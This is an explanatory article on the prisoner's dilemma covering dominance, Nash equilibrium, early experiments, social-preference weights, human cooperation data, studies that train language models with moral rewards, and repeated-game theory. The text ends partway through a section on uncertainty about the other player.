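# Self-interested machines in the prisoner's dilemma: how their strategies are optimised, and whether they would choose mutual destruction

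## The prisoner's dilemma and the question about machines

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. It is the best-known example in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy. Researchers have used it to model arms races, price wars and pollution, and since the early 1980s many of its players have been computer programs.

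The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but they both serve longer if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

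The same problem can arise without any crime. Suppose Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one, and each must decide separately whether to give their cap away. Each would like having both caps even more. Bill is better off keeping his cap whether or not Rose gives him hers, and the same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps and miss a swap they both wanted.

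### The payoff table

In each story, a player can either cooperate or defect. Cooperating, such as by staying silent or handing over the cap, leaves both players better off if both do it than if both defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
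| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four payoffs has a letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 that a player gets for defecting against a cooperator. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3. P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1. S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector, is 0.

The order of these payoffs, T > R > P > S, creates the dilemma. Many authors add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which matters when the same players meet repeatedly. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating every time. If T were 7, taking turns would bring them 3.5 a round, more than they would get from steady cooperation.

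### Why a self-interested player defects

Suppose that A and B play once, and that each has to move without knowing the other's choice. A can reason as follows.

1. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting.
2. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.
3. B must do one or the other, so defecting pays A more in every case.
4. B faces the same numbers and reaches the same conclusion. Both defect, and each gets 1 where each could have had 3.

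Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument requires only that each player know his or her own payoffs, so A does not have to predict B's move or assume that B is rational. Even if A were certain that B would cooperate, A would get 5 for defecting and only 3 for cooperating.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each earns its player the most possible against the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. The other three outcomes are not equilibria, because if both cooperate, one who switches to defection rises from 3 to 5, and if only one cooperates, that player rises from 0 to 1 by defecting.

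*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) includes a game with this structure among six small examples. Each player gains 1 if both cooperate and loses 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 10 and the cooperator loses 10. Nash gave mutual defection as the solution, without comment. The definition of an equilibrium does not require it to be good for anyone. Flood and Dresher thought their game was a counterexample to the view that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

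### What the payoffs stand for

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses moves, whether a person, a company or a program. A self-interested agent's objective includes only its own payoff, not the other player's gains or losses. The term implies nothing about feelings. A payoff is whatever the agent's objective counts, which doesn't have to be money or freedom. For a program, it might be points, sales or completed tasks. Two programs raising funds for different hospitals could face the payoffs in the table above, and each would have the same reason to defect, though few people would call the hospitals selfish.

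Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, objects that the standard analysis leaves out much of what moves people. A prisoner might stay silent out of honour, because silence is best for the pair as a team, or because they believe the partner will reason the same way and reach the same answer. Another might be willing to stay silent but confess for fear that the partner will confess. Most game theorists endorse only the prisoner who compares their own possible sentences and confesses because that is better whatever the partner does. They can reply that honour and loyalty belong in the payoffs, but then the numbers change and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Amadae holds that commitments and principles do not fit into payoffs at all.

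This objection is serious when the players are human, but much weaker when the player is a machine whose designers gave it an objective containing only its own payoff. Such a program lacks honour and team spirit because nobody put them in, so the dominance argument fits it better than it fits a human prisoner.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program tries moves, receives a number as a reward, and gradually shifts towards the moves that brought higher numbers, so it has an explicit payoff to maximise. A large language model has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it read a description of the game and write down a move. Experimenters have to find out what, if anything, it maximises when it plays.

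### Strategies for repeated play

The dominance argument applies to the one-shot game, which is played only once. In an iterated game, the same two players play repeatedly, and each can respond to the other's earlier moves. A strategy is then a rule that picks a move for every possible history. Even five rounds allow over two billion strategies, according to the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*. One way to reach that figure is to count the sequences of moves a player may have seen the other make. There is 1 possible sequence before the first round, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 before the next four, or 31 in all. A rule that chooses between two moves in each of 31 situations can take 2³¹ forms, about 2.1 billion.

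Four strategies turn up throughout the literature:

- Always defect: defect in every round, whatever happens.
- Tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous move.
- Grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect in every later round.
- Win-stay lose-shift: cooperate in the first round, then repeat the last move if it brought 5 or 3 and change it if it brought 1 or 0.

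Here is tit for tat against always defect over five rounds, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat: move | C | D | D | D | D | |
| Always defect: move | D | D | D | D | D | |
| Tit for tat: payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Always defect: payoff | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The tit-for-tat player falls 5 points behind in the first round and no further. A grim-trigger player would have the same record against this opponent. Win-stay lose-shift does worse because it goes back to cooperating after each round of mutual defection. Its payoffs over five rounds are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, for a total of 2, while the defector collects 17.

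So always defect beats its opponent in every one of these matches. But it earns only 9 points against tit for tat, whereas two tit-for-tat players would earn 15 each, and two players who always defect get 5 each. Repetition can sustain cooperation even between players who count only their own totals, though the conditions for this depend heavily on how the game ends.

### The first experiment

In January 1950, before the game had a name, Flood and Dresher tried it on two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams. The two played 100 rounds and could communicate only through their moves. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the payoffs, which were in pennies and favoured Williams. Alchian's payoffs come first.

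| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Each man's payoffs still fall in the order T, R, P, S, so each had the usual reason to defect. If both had defected throughout, which is the equilibrium, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had cooperated throughout, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

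Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78, according to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Those counts and the earnings together imply that both men cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14, while Alchian alone defected in 18 and Williams alone in 8.

Williams was the first to see the value of cooperating. Econlib (2013) reprinted an account by the economist Barkley Rosser in which Alchian was "taking his sweet time about reciprocating". After about ten rounds both men mostly cooperated, but Alchian was unhappy that Williams was earning more and still defected occasionally. Williams retaliated by defecting in the next round. "The stinker," he wrote in his log after one of Alchian's defections. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100, when neither could retaliate any more.

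Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not generally play Nash equilibria. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory to specify what two bargainers would pay each other.

Nash read a draft and disagreed. In comments that Roth reprints, Nash argued that 100 rounds between the same two people amount to "one large multimove game", because each move affects the replies that follow. He accepted that over exactly 100 rounds, the only true equilibrium is still for both players to defect throughout. But he said it is very nearly an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects and then defect in every later round, a strategy known as grim trigger.

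With these payoffs the shortfall is tiny. Against a grim-trigger opponent, the best alternative is to defect only in the last round, which would have gained Alchian half a penny and Williams a penny. Nash added that the pair of strategies is an exact equilibrium if the players cannot tell when the game will stop. To test the theory properly, he would have rotated the players and hidden everyone's choices until the end. He was also struck by how much money the two men had failed to collect, remarking that "one would have thought them more rational."

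Flood and Dresher printed these comments and kept their own interpretation, but Nash's argument was stronger. Each player could reward and punish the other in later rounds, so their cooperation reveals little about what either would have done in a single round. One pair of colleagues playing for pennies is also weak evidence, although Roth notes that later experimenters have often found the same mixture of cooperation and defection, far from the equilibrium and well short of full cooperation. Nash's point also applies to programs, since one that cooperates through a long match may still defect in a game it plays only once.

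### Two questions about a self-interested machine

The dominance argument implies that a self-interested machine would end in mutual defection if it plays once and can neither read nor influence the other player. Most of the interesting cases relax one of those conditions.

Whether such a machine would choose mutual destruction, an outcome that ruins both players and than which no outcome is worse for either, is a separate question. People easily confuse the two questions, and the game's history makes the confusion more likely. RAND pursued game theory with nuclear strategy in mind, and Amadae recounts that the nuclear standoff was the first concrete problem to which theorists applied the prisoner's dilemma.

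Mutual defection gives each player 1, for a combined total of 2, the lowest in the payoff table. But the worst payoff for either player is the 0 that goes to a lone cooperator, and avoiding that 0 is half of the reason for defecting. No outcome ruins both players, since whenever one gets 0 the other gets 5. A machine that defects in this game has therefore not shown that it is willing to bring about mutual ruin.

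An agent that counts only its own payoff would rank mutual destruction last, but it chooses only its own move, and the outcome depends on both players' moves. This is how two players who both prefer the 3 from mutual cooperation end up with the 1 from mutual defection. Whether self-interest could lead them to mutual destruction depends on the payoffs. If mutual defection gave each player less than 0, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, cooperating would be the better reply to a defector. Defecting would then no longer dominate, and the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

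## Choosing what the agent maximises

Whether a machine defects in the one-shot game depends on its objective, and somebody has to choose that objective. A designer who asks a program to do well in the prisoner's dilemma might mean that it should earn as many points as possible, that it should finish ahead of the other player, or that the two players should earn as much as possible between them. One formula covers all of these:

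value to the agent = own payoff + a × other player's payoff

The weight a is the value the agent places on one point for the other player, measured in its own points. A self-interested agent has a = 0. An agent that maximises joint payoff has a = 1, and an agent that maximises relative score, its own payoff minus the other's, has a = −1. The table gives the value of each outcome to A.

| | Own payoff (a = 0) | Joint payoff (a = 1) | Relative score (a = −1) |
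|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Only A cooperates | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Only A defects | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

### How much weight cooperation needs

To find where cooperation starts to pay, compare A's two moves against each move by B.

1. If B cooperates, A's value is 3 + 3a for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Cooperating is better if a is above 2/3.
2. If B defects, A's value is 5a for cooperating and 1 + a for defecting. Cooperating is better if a is above 1/4.

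Each threshold is A's gain from defecting divided by B's loss. If B cooperates, A gains 2 points by defecting and B loses 3, so A cooperates only if it values a point for B at more than 2/3 of a point for itself. If B defects, A gains 1 point by defecting and B loses 4, so the threshold is 1/4.

Defection is therefore dominant when a is below 1/4, and cooperation is dominant when a is above 2/3. Between them, A's best move is the opposite of B's. When a = 1/2, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 4.5, but against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5. If both players have this weight, the game has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, even though each gives weight to the other's payoff. In a third equilibrium, both randomise and cooperate with probability 2/3. Both then defect in one game out of nine, and each averages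 about 2.6 points, less than the 3 each would get if both always cooperated.

For other payoffs, the thresholds are (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector. Lowering T from 5 to 4 gives payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which many experiments with machines use. Both thresholds are then 1/3, so there is no middle range. No single amount of concern for the other player guarantees cooperation, because the amount needed depends on the payoffs.

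Two agents that maximise their joint payoff always cooperate with each other. But such an agent also keeps cooperating with a player that always defects, because cooperating brings the pair 5 points a round and defecting brings them 2. The agent itself earns 0 in every round.

In some other games, even agents that care almost entirely about a common goal do badly. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower number is the quality of the whole service. Each agent's payoff is that overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for picking the lower number or 2 for a tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and this continues down to 0. The only equilibrium is for both to pick 0, which gives each a payoff of 2 and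 is the worst possible result for the people using the service. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the common goal, but the agents still end at 0.

### Relative score and spite

With a = −1 the game becomes zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, because the players score equally. This removes the usual reason to cooperate in an iterated game. A self-interested agent that provokes its partner into lasting defection loses 2 points a round, because it earns 1 instead of 3. For an agent with weight a, that loss is 2(1 + a), which is zero at a = −1. An agent that maximises relative score can defect in every round without ever falling behind, and it gains 5 whenever the other cooperates.

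A designer can therefore produce a permanent defector by rewarding wins rather than high scores. The two aims are easy to confuse, but in tournaments the programs that win their matches often do not score well.

An agent with a negative weight is spiteful, meaning that it counts the other player's loss as a gain. If A gives up c points to destroy h of B's, A's value changes by −c − ah, which is positive only if a is below −c/h. For example, A will give up 1 point to destroy 3 of B's if a is below −1/3. At a = −1, A will accept any loss that is smaller than the loss it causes B, so it would give up 100 points to destroy 101. A prefers an outcome in which both players lose the same amount only if a is below −1, in which case it also prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

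If a = 0, the change is −c, so a self-interested agent never gives up points just to harm the other player. It may do so if the harm benefits it later, such as by making the other player behave better. It also has no reason to avoid harm that comes with a gain. When it defects on a cooperator, it gains 2 points and the other loses 3, and it would make the same choice if the other lost 3,000.

### What people bring to the game

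Human players seem to care about more than a weighted sum of payoffs. One thing many of them dislike is inequality. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this, which for two players is:

value = own payoff − α × (points behind the other) − β × (points ahead of the other)

Economists often call α envy and β guilt. If both players make the same move, neither is ahead, so the payoffs stay at 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting. If only one defects, the defector is 5 points ahead, so the cooperator's payoff of 0 becomes −5α and the defector's payoff of 5 becomes 5 − 5β.

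A player with these preferences always does better to defect against a defector. Against a cooperator, it does better to cooperate if 3 is more than 5 − 5β, that is, if β is above 0.4. A player with that much guilt does best to match the other's move, whereas a player with a moderate positive a does best to do the opposite. If two players both have β above 0.4, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a one-shot game. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so each player will cooperate only if it expects the other to.

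*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) gives human estimates of α and β from an experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger. The 112 participants played several games, including six prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. The estimates for the whole group were 0.16 for α and 0.24 for β. With a β of 0.24, exploiting a cooperator in the standard game is worth 3.8, more than the 3 from cooperating.

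Most subjects exploited cooperators. As second movers, subjects cooperated 31% of the time after the first mover cooperated and 6% after the first mover defected. How often they returned cooperation depended heavily on the payoffs. Returning cooperation is worthwhile only if β exceeds (T − R)/(T − S). That threshold was 0.56 in the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, where 15% returned cooperation, and 0.08 in the game with payoffs of 80, 75, 30 and 20, where 50% did.

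Players who cooperate if and only if the other does are conditional cooperators. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) found that most second movers changed strategy from game to game and few were conditional cooperators in all eight games, so conditional cooperation was mostly not a fixed trait. Second movers returned cooperation more often when defecting would gain them little and when it would greatly reduce the first mover's payoff. The second mover's gain and the first mover's loss also set the thresholds for *a*.

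People also enforce norms at their own expense. In some group experiments, players can pay to reduce the earnings of members who contribute little. People do pay, and cooperation then rises or at least stops declining. If everyone cared only about money, nobody would pay in the last round, and by the same reasoning nobody would pay in earlier rounds.

The inequality formula explains some of this. Suppose a lone cooperator, who has 0 points to the defector's 5, can give up 1 point to take 3 from the defector. This would reduce the gap from 5 to 3, which is worthwhile if α is above 1/2. That is about three times the estimate for van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects, so either a minority who strongly dislike inequality do the punishing, or something other than inequality, such as anger, motivates it.

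A self-interested machine would respond to such punishment. If it expects to lose 3 points for exploiting a cooperator, it gets 2 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. But in a one-shot game it would never give up points to punish anyone else, so a group made up entirely of such machines would have nobody to enforce a norm against exploiting cooperators.

### How often people cooperate in a single game

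If people cared only about their own payoffs, none of them would cooperate in a one-shot game. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of experiments and found that the results were usually inconsistent with pure self-interest, which even predicted the wrong direction for the effect of monetary stakes. A later meta-analysis, *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), covered 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants.

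Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives an average cooperation rate of about 37% from meta-analyses of one-shot games, near the middle of the range for the 25 language models in the same study. Rates vary widely around that average. Among van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects, 18% to 43% cooperated when moving first, depending on the payoffs. Some of them may have hoped that the second player would cooperate in return, which is not possible when both move at once.

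Researchers disagree about which payoffs matter most. Mengel measured the risk of cooperating as (P − S)/P, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and the temptation to defect as (T − R)/T. With the standard payoffs, risk is 1 and temptation is 0.4. Risk best explained the differences between one-shot games, and temptation those between games with a fixed number of rounds. Mengel concluded that policymakers would probably do better to make cooperation less risky than to make defection less tempting.

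Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) challenge this in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. Mengel's data include 73 games played once or with random partners, some of which do not meet the two usual conditions on the payoffs. When they kept only the games that meet both, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect once they controlled for how much more mutual cooperation pays than mutual defection.

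They then ran their own experiments with 1,993 people. The main experiments used eight games that varied risk, temptation and the gain from mutual cooperation independently. Cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation in every experiment. Risk had no detectable effect, and temptation mattered only when the same person played several games. These experiments are better evidence than a comparison of studies that differ in many other ways. The results fit poorly with the self-interest model, in which none of these changes should matter.

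### Is human cooperation just long-run self-interest?

People who cooperate may be thinking further ahead, since they often meet the same partners again and others hear how they behaved. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that repetition is many game theorists' standard explanation for why people cooperate more than the one-shot analysis suggests.

Experimental data support this explanation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports data from a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which subjects played 100 rounds for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The 92 people who kept the same partner cooperated 56.1% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the 96 whose partners changed between rounds. About half of the cooperation thus depended on having a lasting partner.

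The other half is harder to explain this way. People cooperate in carefully controlled, anonymous, one-shot games for real money, with nothing to gain later. In the second main experiment by Gächter and colleagues, each person played one game, once, and the gain from mutual cooperation still affected their choices. Some people also cooperate when a long game is about to end, and Affonso gives typical rates of 10% to 20% in the final round.

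Defenders of the self-interest explanation can argue that people bring their habits into the laboratory. Someone who has spent a lifetime among neighbours and colleagues may cooperate with a stranger without working out whether doing so is in their interest. These experiments cannot rule this out, because anonymity removes the incentive to cooperate during the experiment but leaves existing habits in place.

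The origin of people's habit of cooperating makes little difference to someone building a machine, though. Even if the habit began as self-interest, it now leads people to cooperate when doing so leaves them worse off. A program that maximises its own payoff in single games never acquires the habit. One that learns in repeated games might, but only if its training rewards cooperation in those games and it doesn't distinguish them from single ones.

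### Writing norms into the reward

Designers can also try to supply what the narrow objective leaves out. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried this with a small language model, the version of Google's Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on an iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the payoff table and each player's last move. It called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model could not simply recall textbook answers.

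The researchers compared four rewards. They trained the model for 1,000 episodes on each and repeated every run with five random seeds. In the runs below, the opponent played tit for tat.

| Reward | What the model received for each move | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own payoff | To defect almost always |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting on a player who had just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never to defect on a cooperator, and to cooperate in general |
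| Utilitarian | Both players' payoffs added together | To cooperate, so that both cooperated |
| Game plus deontological | Its own payoff, minus 3 for defecting on a player who had just cooperated | To cooperate about half the time, but avoid defecting on a cooperator |

The game reward corresponds to a = 0 and the utilitarian reward to a = 1. The deontological reward is a rule about conduct and ignores the payoffs. Combining this rule with the model's own payoff made conditional cooperation the better policy. With these payoffs, defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does, but defecting after the other has cooperated also brings a penalty of 3, which outweighs the gain. There is no penalty after the other has defected, so defecting remains the better choice in that case.

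The model trained on its own payoff did not find the most profitable strategy against tit for tat, an opponent against which steady cooperation earns more than steady defection. A likely reason is that the training rewarded each move separately, so the model had little incentive to account for the retaliation that followed. Short-sighted training can therefore lead an agent into mutual defection even when cooperation is in its long-run interest.

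Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could change a selfish model. They trained the model on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. It became more cooperative during training, but less so than models trained only on moral rewards. In later tests, the two kinds of model played similarly.

The models then played four other games with new names for the moves. The deontological model almost never defected on a cooperator in any of them. The utilitarian model did worse because it cooperated whatever the payoffs were. In one game, each player gets 4 if both choose the move labelled as defection and only 1 if both cooperate. Mutual defection would have maximised the joint payoff, but the model kept cooperating. It had learned to cooperate, which maximises the total in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than to maximise the total in any game.

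The researchers also swapped the meanings of the two original move names. The selfish model kept choosing the name that had meant defection, and so appeared highly moral. When they described an everyday dilemma about cleaning a shared house, with no payoffs, the models' choices were closer to random but still leaned towards what each had learned. These results support the argument in *MoralReason* (2025) that the training and test games were too similar to show that the moral principles had generalised.

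Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, extended the method to larger models. Singh found that moral rewards made a 27-billion-parameter model much harder to talk out of ethical choices, but lowered its accuracy on a standard ethics test by about 11 percentage points.

Joint payoff and inequity aversion both require the agent to know what the other player received, which can be difficult in practice. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) avoid this requirement in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each of their agents learns to predict its own rewards, watches what happens to the others, and estimates what it would have received in their place. It then uses these estimates in an objective such as Fehr and Schmidt's.

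This approach was tested in three simulated games in which agents have to do unrewarded work or hold back from a shared resource. In one of them, Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. In all three games, the best of these agents earned more in total than agents that pursued only their own rewards. Inequity-averse agents in Clean Up even outproduced agents that could see everyone's true rewards, and the worst-off among them received more than twice as much. The estimates are less reliable when agents value different things, because each agent judges the others' situations by its own tastes.

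These experiments also showed that the arrangements with the highest total often left one agent with almost nothing, because the total does not depend on who does the work. Penalties for unfairness, however, can lower the total. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), which added a guilt penalty to agents' rewards, the agents with no penalty reached the highest total return during training because nothing discouraged them from taking risks.

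Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on worked examples instead of rewards. One version was trained on 400 examples of purely self-interested reasoning. The other, the moral version, was trained on 400 examples that gave equal weight to the agent's own expected payoff and to what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. When moving second, the self-interested version never cooperated, while the moral version cooperated 89% of the time after the first player cooperated and 6% after the first player defected. The self-interested version was not fully consistent, because it always cooperated when moving first, even where its stated beliefs about the other player made defecting more profitable.

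Lu and colleagues then had the models set prices as two competing sellers. For sellers, mutual cooperation means keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. The moral version set lower prices than the self-interested one, whether the prompt encouraged collusion or competition. Lower prices are good for customers, but they conflict with the formula, because a seller who considers what it would earn if both charged the same price should favour a high one. As with the utilitarian model that cooperated when it should have defected, training produced behaviour that did not match the designers' written objective.

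## Fixing how long the game lasts

In a single game, a program that maximises only its own payoff defects. In an iterated game, its best strategy depends on when the match will end and what the players know about the ending. Whoever sets up the match, or writes the prompt that describes it to a language model, can choose a single round, a number of rounds that both players know, or an end that neither can predict.

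### A known last round

Suppose A and B both know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Game theorists solve this game by starting from the last round, a method called backward induction.

1. In round 10, neither player can reward or punish the other afterwards. The round is a one-shot game, so both defect.
2. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating cannot buy any later cooperation, so both defect.
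3. The same reasoning applies to round 8, then round 7, and so on back to round 1.

Each player ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have brought. A longer match does not help. Over 1,000 rounds, each would get 1,000 points instead of 3,000.

This argument assumes much more about the players than dominance does. In round 10, A needs to know only its own payoffs. In round 9, A must also know that B will defect in round 10, and therefore that B is rational, meaning that B picks whatever gives it the higher payoff. In round 8, A must also know that B expects A to defect in round 10, and therefore that B knows A is rational. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge about the other player, so round 1 requires nine layers. Theorists usually assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, which Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) define in *Rational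 Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* to mean that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

The players must also keep that knowledge despite evidence against it. If B cooperates in round 1, which the argument rules out for a rational player, A must still believe that B is rational. Otherwise, the argument no longer establishes what A should do in round 2.

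A shorter proof replaces the layers of knowledge with the assumption that each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy, which real players often fail to do. If a pair of strategies leads to any cooperation, there is a last round in which either player cooperates. By defecting in that round and every later one, that player would gain at once and lose nothing afterwards, because the other player was going to defect in the later rounds anyway. So no pair of strategies that leads to any cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

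Both arguments also depend on the players agreeing which round is last. The mathematician Abraham Neyman showed in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

### An unknown end

Now suppose that after every round the match continues with the same probability δ, called the continuation probability. The match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and backward induction cannot start because no round is certain to be the last.

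If B plays grim trigger, A can expect these totals:

- Cooperating throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Defecting throughout: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good for A as defecting if δ is 1/2 or more. By defecting, A gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round, so the expected number of later rounds must be at least one for cooperating to be as good. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Waiting before defecting doesn't change the comparison, since the future looks the same from every round. B can't punish A more harshly than by defecting forever, because A can always secure 1 point a round by defecting too. So if δ is below 1/2, no pair of strategies can sustain steady mutual cooperation.

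Tit for tat punishes less severely, so it needs a higher δ. A can defect once, accept a payoff of 0 while B retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. This gains A 2 points in one round and loses 3 in the next, so it is unprofitable only if 3δ is at least 2, which means δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3. A player who profits from doing this once will keep doing it, alternating between defection and cooperation for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²).

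| Continuation probability | Average rounds | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout | Alternate against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

When the chance of another round is 0.9 or 0.75, cooperating is the best reply to either strategy. At 0.25, the match will probably end before any punishment arrives, so defecting earns more and steady mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. At 0.6, which is between the two thresholds, cooperating with tit for tat earns 7.5. Permanent defection earns only 6.5, but alternating between defecting and cooperating earns 7.8, so tit for tat deters the first and not the second.

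Players can sometimes take turns exploiting each other when they cannot sustain steady cooperation. The player who cooperates gets 0 now in return for a likely 5 in the next round. If players respond to a skipped turn by defecting permanently, taking turns is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the player who cooperates first is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

Another weakness of tit for tat is that whenever its threat is strong enough to deter defection, a self-interested player would rather not carry it out. Suppose both players use tit for tat and B defects once by mistake. If A retaliates, the two fall into alternating defections and average 2.5 points a round, whereas if A forgives, both go back to 3. A scores more by forgiving when the chance of another round is above 2/3, which is also the level needed to deter defection. Grim trigger does not have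 this problem, because defecting is the best reply to a player who will defect for ever.

A program's own discounting has the same effect as a shorter match. Many reinforcement learning systems count a point in the next round as some fraction of a point now, and the effective δ is this fraction times the continuation probability. If the fraction is 0.5 and the continuation probability is 0.9, the effective δ is 0.45. Cooperation is then not an equilibrium for two such programs, even though their match lasts ten rounds on average. Training that rewards each move separately brings the fraction close to zero. Even a program that discounts future points only slightly may fail to learn a cooperative equilibrium when one exists.

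### What the folk theorem leaves open

A high continuation probability makes many other outcomes possible. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) states the folk theorem, which holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs in equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the four outcomes produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, which here is 1 point a round.

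An average of 3 points each meets both conditions, but so do very unequal divisions. Suppose B always cooperates and A defects every second round, so A averages 4 points and B 1.5. At δ = 0.9 this is an equilibrium if any departure leads to permanent defection, because B does better to accept an average of 1.5 a round than to defect and get 1 a round afterwards.

Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. Cooperating with a player who always defects earns one point less than defecting and doesn't change that player's later moves. The folk theorem therefore shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium, so a designer can't assume that two patient, self-interested programs will reach it.

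One way to judge which equilibrium is more likely is to ask how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperation is worth the risk. Suppose A must choose between grim trigger and always defect, and thinks B will play one of the two. At δ = 0.75, grim trigger earns A 12 against grim trigger and 3 against always defect, while always defect earns 8 and 4. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if A thinks the chance that B also plays it is above 20%. This break-even belief is about 6% at δ = 0.9, 50% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.5. Cooperation is called risk dominant if the break-even belief is 50% or less. In the standard game, cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 but risk dominant only from 0.6.

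### Doubt about the other player

Self-interested players can also cooperate when they know which round is the last. Kreps and colleagues supposed that B thinks A is probably self-interested but might be a player who can only play tit for tat. A self-interested A then has a reason to imitate tit for tat.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that its opponent is playing tit for tat, neither player has defected, and 100 rounds remain. We count only points above the 1 per round that mutual defection would bring.

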